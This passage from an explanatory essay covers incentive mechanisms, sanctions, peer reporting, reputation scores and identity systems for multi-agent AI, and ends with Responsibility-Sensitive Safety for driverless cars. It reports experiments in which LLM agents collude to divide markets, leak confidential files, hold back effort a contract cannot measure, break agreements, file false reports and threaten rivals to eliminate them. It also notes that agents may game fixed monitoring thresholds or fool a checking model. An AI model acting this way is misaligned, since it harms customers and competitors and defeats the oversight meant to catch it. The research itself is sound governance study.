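The landlord has to know what power is worth to each firm to set the price at 2, and the firms have a reason to lie. Suppose A claims that it wants only 4 kilowatts. B wants 6, so the claims add up to 10 and the landlord sees no need to charge for power. A then gets 4 free kilowatts, which are worth 24 to it, instead of the 18 it nets by being honest, but the total value to the two firms falls to 42.

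The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the loss it causes the others. The landlord asks both firms for their values and chooses the split with the highest total value. If A weren't there, B would draw 6 kilowatts and get 18. With A there, B draws 4 and gets 16, so A pays 2 in total. If B weren't there, A would draw 8 and get 32 instead of 30, so B also pays 2 in total. After these payments, A is left with 28 and B with 14.

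If A claims to want only 4, it gets a value of 24 and pays nothing, which is worse than the 28 it gets by being honest. If it exaggerates until the landlord gives it 8, it gets a value of 32 but pays the 8 that B loses, and ends up with 24 again. Honesty is best because A's payoff equals its own value plus B's reported value, minus the 18 that B would have had alone. A cannot change the 18, so it does best when the landlord maximises the sum of the other two, which happens when A reports honestly. This makes the mechanism incentive compatible.

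One drawback is that the landlord ends up with 4 and cannot simply give the money back. For example, if the landlord passes A's payment on to B, B gains by exaggerating how much A's presence harms it. Negotiations between parties with private information have related limits.

The mechanism also doesn't make anyone obey the result. A is entitled to 6 kilowatts but would gain 2 units of value by drawing 8. Either a separate breaker has to hold A to 6 kilowatts, or the expected fine for drawing 8 has to exceed that gain.

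Similar methods could allocate use of the aisle itself. Dafoe and colleagues cite work that treats route planning for several robots as an auction in which the robots buy paths that don't collide. This approach would suit a rule that lets only one robot into the aisle at a time.

### What the calculations take for granted

So far we have assumed that the landlord knows speeding gains a firm exactly 1. If an urgent delivery raises the gain to 3, a fine of 11 no longer deters A, which will speed and treat the fine as a delivery charge. That may be acceptable if B is the only one harmed and is compensated, but it doesn't protect pedestrians. To enforce the speed limit reliably, the landlord has to base the fine on the largest gain a firm might get from speeding.

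For a fine to work, the firm also has to be able to pay it. A company with 5 in the bank can lose only 5, whether the fine is 11 or 1,100. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the gain from breaking a rule is larger than the biggest difference in payment the rule-maker can impose, the best outcome cannot be an equilibrium. Requiring a deposit before entry would make the fine enforceable, but only up to the size of the deposit.

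A and B can also collude. If they agree that A will claim to want exactly 6 kilowatts and B exactly 4, the landlord splits the power as before, but neither appears to take power the other wants, so both payments drop to zero. Only the landlord loses here, but in a market, collusion between sellers is itself the harm that a rule is meant to stop.

Finally, the agents have to respond to incentives, and the agents on the two roads did not. Language models may also lack the fixed preferences that these mechanisms need. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism fails when an agent's preferences change with its prompt. The result does not rule out other mechanisms.

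### Fining AI firms for collusion

*Institutional AI*, an experiment Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published in January 2026, tests whether penalties work on language models. It uses nearly the same inequality, in which the probability of enforcement times the expected sanction must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. The inequality has no term for wrongful penalties.

Each simulated market had two AI-run firms and two goods. In every round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good fell as its total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. Firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one good. This benefits the firms at their customers' expense, so the rule against it protects outsiders, and the firms have no reason to want it.

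The researchers wrote the rules as a public graph showing the five states a firm could be in (active, warning, fined, suspended or credited) and every permitted move between them. A program called the Oracle used fixed thresholds, with no language model, to watch for four signs of collusion, including high concentration and firms that specialised in one good. Another program, the Controller, imposed the penalties. It could make only the moves in the graph, and it logged each one.

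Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. After two rounds of healthier competition, a firm earned a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, the firms received a notice explaining their status and how to recover. The system never changed an agent's chosen output.

The 90 runs for each set-up covered three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, built from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collusion was scored from 0 to 4:

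| | No governance | Written prohibition only | Rule graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Sanctions reduced the average score for all six pairs. The written prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the Grok pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60.

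The threat of a fine did not stop the agents from starting to collude. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It looks as if the agents drifted into dividing the market and backed off after they were penalized.

The result probably overstates how well the rule protected customers. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that make up the collusion score. A firm could learn to keep both down and still restrict output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The firms' total profits also fell by 16%, but the fines came out of profits, so the fall doesn't establish that customers benefited. Only the sanctioned firms received feedback every round, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

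### When a written rule was enough

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, got a very different result with written rules. An agent working for one organisation had a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. Using an outside specialist was worth 10 points and using the inside one was worth between 2 and 10, but sending the file outside without approval was forbidden. With no rule in the prompt, the agent broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed rule reduced it to zero without any enforcement.

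The two experiments differ in how much agents had to give up to comply. An agent with the confidential file could ask for approval and still get 9 points, so it never had to give up more than 1 point to obey. The firms in the Cournot market had no such alternative and gave up profit round after round. The detailed rule also closed a loophole by stating that reformatting a file does not lift the restriction on it.

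Details of the prompt's wording affected behavior in ways that would be hard to predict. Agents committed 7 violations when given a third prompt, which contained the detailed rule and the file's original permissions. It seems sensible to write rules clearly, since this takes very little effort, but not to rely on them where agents gain a lot by breaking them.

### Contracts and mediators

The firms could also create incentives themselves, without a landlord or regulator. Suppose they sign a contract under which a firm pays the other 2 if its robot speeds. Each firm then gets 3 by going slow and 2 by speeding, whatever the other does. Alternatively, they could let a mediator control the robots. The mediator would commit to going slow if both firms hand over their robots and fast if only one does. If B hands over its robot, A gets 3 by doing the same and at most 2 by refusing. This needs no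 fines, but both firms have to trust the mediator with their robots.

Repeated meetings can have the same effect. Suppose that after each trip there is an 80% chance of another, and each firm goes slow until the other speeds, then speeds on every later trip. If both firms follow this strategy, each earns an average total of 15. A firm that speeds from the start instead earns 4 on the first trip and an average of 8 over all later trips, for a total of 12.

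In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues prove that contracts and mediation can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition can too if another round is likely enough, as can a reputation system with a detailed enough history. The proof does not show that agents will reach such an outcome. For example, if neither firm hands its robot to the mediator, neither gains by being the first to do so, and both keep speeding.

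The researchers then tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games of this type. They told each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated users keep switching to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After users switch |
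|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the past of earlier partners too | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own past only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column is encouraging because it shows that competition between models, which usually seems like a reason to expect worse behaviour, can favour cooperation. The models that cooperated sensibly did best under contracts, mediation or repetition, although the more cooperative models died out when there was no mechanism. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the group.

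But the software applied every contract payment automatically and without mistakes. In terms of the aisle example, p was 1 and q was 0. Agents that must carry out a contract themselves behave worse. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models broke their agreements when convenient, and concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude. For example, an enforceable contract would help two firms divide a market between them.

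Contracts did badly in a more complicated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter three goods for 200 rounds, and added up to 16 saboteurs that took goods and never delivered. Honest agents' total scores were 1,556 with a mediator, 1,288 with a regulator that issued escalating fines, 1,209 with only communication, and 1,130 with contracts that penalized breach. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, broke 21% of those that came due, and made less than a quarter as many trades as they did with only communication.

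The lowest score, 685, came when agents could punish another agent by spending 1 point to remove 3 of its points. Each punishment destroys 4 points in total, so a low score is partly a result of the design. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. They may well be right, but they ran each condition only once, and the agents traded fairly successfully without any mechanism, which left little for penalties to improve.

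### Do agents also have to care about one another?

Huang and colleagues argue that even well-designed incentives leave a loss that only the agents' own motives can remove. A contract can depend only on what somebody can observe and prove. If two situations call for different actions but differ only in ways that nobody can observe and prove, the contract must apply the same rule to both. They prove that if each available rule fails in at least some situations to make the best outcome an equilibrium, then no rule achieves the best possible total.

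As stated, this nearly assumes the conclusion. The cases where they show that the condition holds are more informative. One is the limit on fines described above, and another is a violation that leaves the same evidence as compliance. Suppose a firm saves 1 by skipping the service on its robot's brakes, and the camera records the same slow robot either way. Then p equals q, so (p − q)F is zero however large the fine F is.

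Their remedy is a prosocial agent, which maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone. In the aisle, speeding gains a firm 1 and lowers the total by 1, so an agent with λ above 1 goes slow without any fine. A smaller λ still reduces the penalty needed. If λ is 0.5 and the agents leave fines out of the total, the expected penalty only has to exceed 0.5. With the bad camera from before, a fine of 6 is enough, and a compliant firm keeps 2.4, which is more than the 2 it gets with no rule, so the firms would now join.

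The experiments used five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set, two agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each also chose a level of effort that no contract could see. The table shows how often they reached the best joint outcome:

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
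| No instruction about motives | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents' observable behavior counted as cooperation in 82% of games, but they often held back effort that the contract could not measure. In a version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

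The bottom row is unsurprising because the researchers told those agents to pursue the quantity they were measuring. The middle row is more interesting because agents with no instruction to be selfish honoured an unenforced agreement about as well as an enforced one. Many deployed agents may be more like these than like the profit-maximisers in the other experiments, but a competing firm can always instruct its agents to be selfish.

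That is also the main difficulty with the proposal. If A sends a prosocial robot into the aisle and B sends a selfish one, A gets 1 and B gets 4. Huang and colleagues accept that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. But then somebody has to inspect the code and turn away agents that fail, which is itself a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial prompts and training depend on well-meaning users or developers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise describes these methods as useful only where providers and users choose to deploy them.

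An older reply from economics is Maskin and Tirole's 1999 argument that a contract doesn't have to describe every situation. If the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists have disputed these conditions, particularly the commitment not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues also limit their own claim to "realistic" mechanisms, or to "common" ones in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*.

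The unavoidable loss may also be small, because its guaranteed minimum is the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest loss from a wrong choice, which could be close to zero. Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about mechanism design, and recommend limiting the possible outcomes and rewarding effort. They aim to reduce inefficiency, which is consistent with some of it being unavoidable.

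The best possible total is often the wrong standard for a safety constraint. Equal quotas on the charging line lose 1 out of 46 but still prevent an overload. The brakes are a harder case because the hidden action is the dangerous one, so a fine for bad brakes can work only if somebody inspects them.

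## Who detects violations, and can rivals be trusted to report one another?

The warehouse fines relied on a camera, and somebody has to run it. That could be the operator of the environment (here the landlord), an outside auditor, or the competing agents.

| Detector | What it can see | What it misses | What it may gain from a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every agent's actions in the environment | Agents' private reasoning and anything done elsewhere | The fine, if it keeps fines, or an advantage for agents of its own |
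| Outside auditor | Logs and equipment that others open to it | Whatever they leave out, and most violations as they happen | Repeat business from a firm it clears, or a fee for each violation it finds |
| Competing agents | What happens near them | Anything further away | A weaker competitor |

Some violations are visible only to the operator. Reid and colleagues give the example of sellers whose agents raise prices in step without exchanging a message. Each firm can read its own agent's logs and find nothing odd, while the marketplace operator can see all the prices move together. The open internet has no operator with that view.

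An auditor is well suited to finding hidden faults, such as the worn brakes, because it can open up the robot. If the robot's owner chooses and pays the auditor, missed faults are probably a bigger worry than invented ones.

Agents are already present where violations happen, so using them as monitors takes few extra resources. Halpern, Kash and Logan designed a system that uses the fees for a service to pay agents to monitor one another. They avoided relying on fines because an agent could leave and rejoin under another identity. In some cases, their design leads to an equilibrium with no violations. Payment gives an agent a reason to monitor, but a competitor may also have a reason to report a violation that never happened.

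### What happened when every report led to removal

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested peer reporting in three simulated environments, each for 15 rounds:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertised products on a social platform, where 64 simulated users each voted for a favourite post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims among other things.
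- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- **A fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish, and each could catch up to 100 per round. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Half the agents in each run were meant to be compliant and half were "bad." The researchers made one kind of bad agent by training a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made three other kinds with prompts, by telling the agent to win at all costs, hinting that it could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, or telling it outright to file reports for that purpose.

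In the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target permanently. With the specially trained agents, this removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments. The bad agents broke the rules more often, but they also filed many false reports, which nobody had trained or told them to do. One reported a seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

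In these two environments, an agent gains as much from removing a compliant rival as from removing a violator. With 16 marketing agents and 64 votes, the average agent gets 4 votes. After one agent leaves, the average rises to about 4.3, whether or not that agent had broken a rule. The most tempting target may be a popular, honest competitor.

In the fishery, the same trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the damage a heavy harvester does to a resource the reporter also needs. If the fish run out, everyone's income stops. The lake regrows at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that catches 100 uses up almost nine agents' shares, so removing it helps the others far more than removing one that catches 11.

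This incentive did not make every agent truthful. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that they eliminated most participants within three rounds. The trained agents seem to have responded to the payoff from reporting, while the prompted ones attacked almost everyone.

Two features of the study's design could have inflated the number of false reports. The prompt asked every agent to consider its place on the leaderboard and, in the same sentence, whether its opponent deserved a report. The researchers also counted a report as false if GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, had not flagged the target. A stronger judge found that GPT-5-mini had missed 20–24% of violators, so some reports counted as false may have been correct. But the overall pattern also appeared with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B, and did not change noticeably with the number of competitors.

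The fishery is a rather favourable case for peer reporting because violations hurt the reporter. If a robot endangers only pedestrians, its rivals have less reason to report it. Two firms that are dividing a market have a strong incentive not to report each other.

### A reliability score for reporters

One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. In the version that Ye and Steinhardt call Checked, a very small language model reads the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, and the mechanism removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent can still file false reports every round without penalty.

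Another version, Backfire, removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. This deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. It also punishes a truthful reporter when the checking model is wrong.

The last two versions, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. They work as follows:

1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
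2. When it reports another agent, the mechanism adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total.
3. Once that total reaches 2/3, the checking model examines the target, and the total goes back to zero.
4. If the model confirms a violation, the mechanism removes the target and credits everyone who contributed to the total with an accurate report. Otherwise it records a false report against each of them.

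In RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a score of

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f).

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports, since two accurate reports make up for each false one. EscRepVote makes every false report more expensive than the one before:

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first false report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the next adds 6 and the one after that adds 9. Here is how the two scores compare:

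| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 accurate, 5 false | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 20 accurate, 10 false | 0.67 | 0.12 |

After one false report, an agent can no longer trigger a check by itself under either formula. Under EscRepVote, it needs 6 accurate reports to bring its score back to 2/3, and after three false reports it needs 36. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

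The escalation eventually penalizes honest agents too. Suppose an honest agent is mistaken in one report out of 20. After 100 reports, it has 95 accurate and 5 false ones, and its score is 97 ÷ 143, or 0.68. After 200 reports, it has 190 accurate and 10 false ones, and its score is 192 ÷ 358, or 0.54, so it can no longer trigger a check alone. A 15-round experiment is too short to show much of this effect. An operator could let old mistakes expire, but that would also help liars.

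### How often the mechanisms removed the right agents

Compared with removing every agent that is reported, the best mechanism removed the same share of violators but about half as many compliant agents. That could make firms more willing to join, since wrongful penalties put them off.

Ye and Steinhardt plot both rates round by round and summarise each curve as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. A ratio of 2 means that, averaged over the range of false positive rates it reached, it removed twice as large a share of violators as random removal would have. The number before each slash is for the specially trained agents, and the number after it is for agents explicitly told to abuse reporting:

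| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on report | 1.33 / 0.91 | 1.10 / 0.74 | 3.14 / 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 / 1.34 | 1.89 / 1.36 | 3.76 / 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 / 3.00 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 4.23 / 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 / 1.63 | 1.41 / 1.62 | 7.65 / 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 / 1.94 | 2.39 / 1.83 | 4.47 / 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and its lowest ratio was 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12. It looks like the safest of the five for an operator that does not know what kind of agents will turn up.

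Backfire did better than EscRepVote against blatant abusers, by a wide margin for the chatbots. Backfire removes an agent for lying at once, while EscRepVote only reduces the weight of its future reports, so the liar stays until somebody reports it for breaking another rule. But Backfire did worse than chance with the specially trained chatbots, so an operator would need to be fairly sure what kind of agents it was facing before choosing Backfire.

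None of the five mechanisms can act on a violation that nobody reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring agents to review randomly chosen peers, or paying a small bonus for accurate reports. They also suggest giving less weight to reports against direct rivals and replacing removal with milder penalties, such as temporary suspension. Milder penalties leave agents less to gain from false reports, but they also deter violations less.

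The checking model is another weak point, because an agent could write posts or reports to fool it. The experiments did not test this, and the mathematical analysis of the scores does not cover agents that coordinate their reports or change tactics as their scores fall. Some bad agents had already begun using private messages to threaten competitors with reports or to recruit others to file them.

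### Starting again under a new name

The simulations had a fixed set of agents, so an agent could not return after removal or replace a bad score with a new one. Both may be easy outside a simulation. Under EscRepVote, an agent with three false reports needs 36 accurate ones to restore its score, but it could instead open a new account and start at 2/3.

An agent that can escape a penalty by taking a new identity therefore loses at most what that identity costs. Suppose the landlord bans every speeding robot it catches, but the firm can register the robot again for a fee of 2. The ban is no harsher than a fine of 2. If the firm has a one in five chance of getting caught, speeding costs it 0.4 on average and still gains it 1.

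Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem for people on the internet. They found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they establish a reputation. In the warehouse, a newly registered robot might have to give way to all others on its first six trips, losing 1 each time. A robot that started over would then lose 6, which is enough to deter speeding.

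But an honest newcomer loses the same 6. Friedman and Resnick proved that the nicer approach, trusting newcomers until they misbehave, cannot sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues. Their proof covers every equilibrium in a large population of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes.

They also considered charging for identities and limiting each participant to a single permanent one. An entry fee of 6 lets the landlord trust a new robot immediately, but it keeps out any firm that expects to earn less than 6 from the aisle. Permanent identities would allow the same immediate trust without excluding those firms, if somebody can make sure that each firm has only one.

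### One principal with many agents

When identities are easy to create, one principal can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and has them praise one another, so a stranger who looks up its reputation finds many apparently independent recommendations.

Reliability scores don't prevent this. A firm could open 20 accounts and use each to report the same compliant rival once. Every new account has a score of 2/3, so every report triggers a check. If the checking model wrongly finds a violation 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one report succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the errors would probably be correlated, since the model would check much the same posts each time, but the firm can also vary its accusations.

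Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind them, according to Reid and colleagues. That is roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but the number of agents that endorse or accuse somebody means very little if most of them could belong to the same person.

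The remedy is to tie each agent to a principal and treat all of that principal's agents as one reporter with one score. A ban can then apply even if the principal sends a different agent. But this makes false reports more harmful, because a rival that could previously remove one competing agent might now remove a whole fleet. A more careful check, perhaps by a person, seems warranted before a penalty that large.

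### Agent identifiers and shared logs

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed shared systems for linking actions to particular agents and to the people or companies responsible for them. An agent identifier could work somewhat like the number plate on a driverless vehicle, which lets the police send a notice to the vehicle's maker.

Parts of this exist already. Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity to a website by signing its requests. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Mature technical standards also exist for digital credentials that work without a central registry.

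As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues such credentials to agents in general. They compare this to the gap Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but an agent running on someone's own computer has no comparable issuer, and nobody can force it to get a credential. Credentials are also difficult to cancel. Current decentralised systems make them expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

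An identifier helps to settle a dispute only if there is also a record of what the agent did. If the two robots collide, each firm's log may show that its own robot was slow. Reid and colleagues propose that each firm sign its own records and add them to a shared log in which any later alteration would be detectable. A firm then couldn't change its account unnoticed after seeing the other's, but its original entry could still be false, so the landlord's camera would still help to decide which firm was wrong.

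These systems reduce privacy. A permanent identifier lets anyone who deals with a firm's agents link those agents' visits and purchases, and a detailed log could show a rival which customers get urgent deliveries. For an individual, the same kinds of records might reveal medical appointments or debts.

Requiring identification can also drive away people a community wants to keep. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, from the Community Data Science Collective, summarises Hill and Shaw's study of online communities that began to require accounts. The requirement deterred low-quality contributions but caused a much larger fall in high-quality ones. These contributors were human, and a registration form won't put off an agent, but its principal may not want to give a name.

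An agent can prove that it is accountable without telling everyone whom it works for. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, recommends credentials that separate authentication from public identification. In the warehouse, a robot could show other robots only a number and proof that a registered firm is responsible for it. The registrar would reveal the firm's name after a confirmed violation. The firms would have to trust the registrar to issue only one credential per firm and to keep the list of names from their competitors.

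## Can a driving rule keep a vehicle safe when others break it?

Fines, bans and reports come after a violation, which may be too late on a road, where a crash can follow within seconds. A car therefore needs a rule that gives it some protection even when other vehicles misbehave. The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

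### Not causing a crash, and not being in one

A car in the middle lane of a motorway with vehicles on all sides cannot escape if they all close in, however good its software is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no car can be guaranteed never to be hit unless it stays parked. RSS therefore has the weaker aim that a car following it should never cause a crash and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

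Suppose a pedestrian with a red light steps in front of a car that has a green light and is too close to stop. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the car is not responsible, but the pedestrian is just as badly hurt. A car could follow RSS perfectly and still crash repeatedly if it shared the road with bad enough drivers.

RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
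2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, even if it is yours.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

RSS turns rules that a driving instructor might teach into formulas, so that software can check at any moment whether a car is following them. Mobileye's researchers wanted rules they could prove safe because test driving would take far too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the driving software.

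### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car accelerates until its software responds, and then brakes fairly gently. To avoid a collision even then, it needs a gap of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

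- **d**: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- **v₁** and **v₂**: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- **ρ**: the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does
- **a**: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- **b**: the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards
- **B**: the hardest braking that the rear car assumes the front car will do

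For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 25 + 1.5 = 26.5 metres and speeds up to 28 m/s. It then needs 28² ÷ 8 = 98 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25² ÷ 16, or about 39 metres. The gap must therefore be 26.5 + 98 − 39, or about 85 metres.

If the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time, it can do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B.

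A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side have no lengthwise gap, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and the drifting car has to stop drifting. When one car follows another in the same lane, the danger begins when the gap between them becomes too short, and the rear car has to brake.

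The guarantee depends on B, the assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in about 31 metres and the rear car needs a gap of about 93 metres. A rear car that kept only 85 metres could, in the worst case, hit the front car at about 28 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 would avoid the collision, and the fifth rule requires the rear car to do so if it can, but it may be unable to on a slippery road.

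### One careful car among careless ones

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows RSS. They consider one pair of vehicles at a time, starting at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper responses prevent a collision until the pair is safe again or has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. A car with many neighbours works out its duty towards each and obeys the strictest. These duties never conflict, partly because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. The proof also covers junctions, pedestrians and vehicles that are out of sight.

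If only one car follows RSS, the guarantee is much weaker. That car will not run into the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Other vehicles can still hit it, but it won't be to blame for a collision with a vehicle it could see, because the other vehicle must have failed to respond properly.

Keeping a long gap to the car in front does help a little against the car behind. Suppose a tailgater follows 20 metres behind the lead car at 25 m/s, takes 1 second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the lead car also brakes at 8 m/s², the tailgater hits it. If the lead car has left enough room in front to brake at only 4 m/s², the tailgater stops in time.

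A careful car can also crash because of how the vehicle ahead responds to a third one. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment around a car stopped in the lane. The follower has about 85 metres to stop, but in the worst case it needs 124.5. RSS lets the follower assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, because allowing for hidden stationary cars would make normal motorway driving impossible. Under RSS, nobody is clearly responsible for this crash, because the front car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

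Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that RSS checks a car only in pairs that include it. A car that keeps braking for no reason can lead the car behind it to brake too, until a third car runs into the second. RSS finds no fault with the first car. They translated the rules into a formal logic of obligations and showed that the rules in effect permit a car to help cause crashes between others. A defender of RSS could correctly reply that the third car would have stopped in time if it had kept its distance, but this defense works only if everyone complies. When drivers follow too closely, needless braking is dangerous, and it seems reasonable to expect a car to avoid it.

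They also found a gap in the right-of-way rule. Because no car may take right of way, one can go only when the others yield. If none does, four driverless cars from four firms could sit at a junction indefinitely, which would be safe but useless. No single car would be breaking the duty to let someone through, because that duty belongs to the group.

### Choosing the numbers

The required gap changes a good deal with the assumptions. These are the results for two cars at 25 m/s, changing only what the left column describes:

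| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 85 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 72 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 93 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 12 m/s² | 98 m |
| Car ahead could stop instantly | 125 m |
| Wet road, with b = 3 and B = 6 m/s² | 105 m |
| Following car never accelerates while responding | 64 m |
| Following car guarantees 6 m/s² of braking | 53 m |

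The values of 4 and 8 m/s² are a rule of thumb from German driving schools, according to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, its notes on a software library for RSS. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, adds that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and questions whether it is possible or tolerable to forbid drivers from using their full braking power. If a child runs into the road, the front car should probably brake as hard as it can, even if the car behind was relying on it not to.

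Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. If each firm chooses its own, a firm that assumes no vehicle ahead will brake harder than 6 m/s² can follow 13 metres closer than its rivals and still say it complies with RSS.

Even a regulator would struggle to find one set of values for all conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a proposal for adjusting safety margins to the surroundings, cites studies of real traffic in which values based on average human driving made vehicles too incautious in bad conditions and needlessly slow in good ones. *SafeCast* (2025), which presents a system for predicting traffic, instead estimates the limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving. This makes the assumptions more realistic, but a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard.

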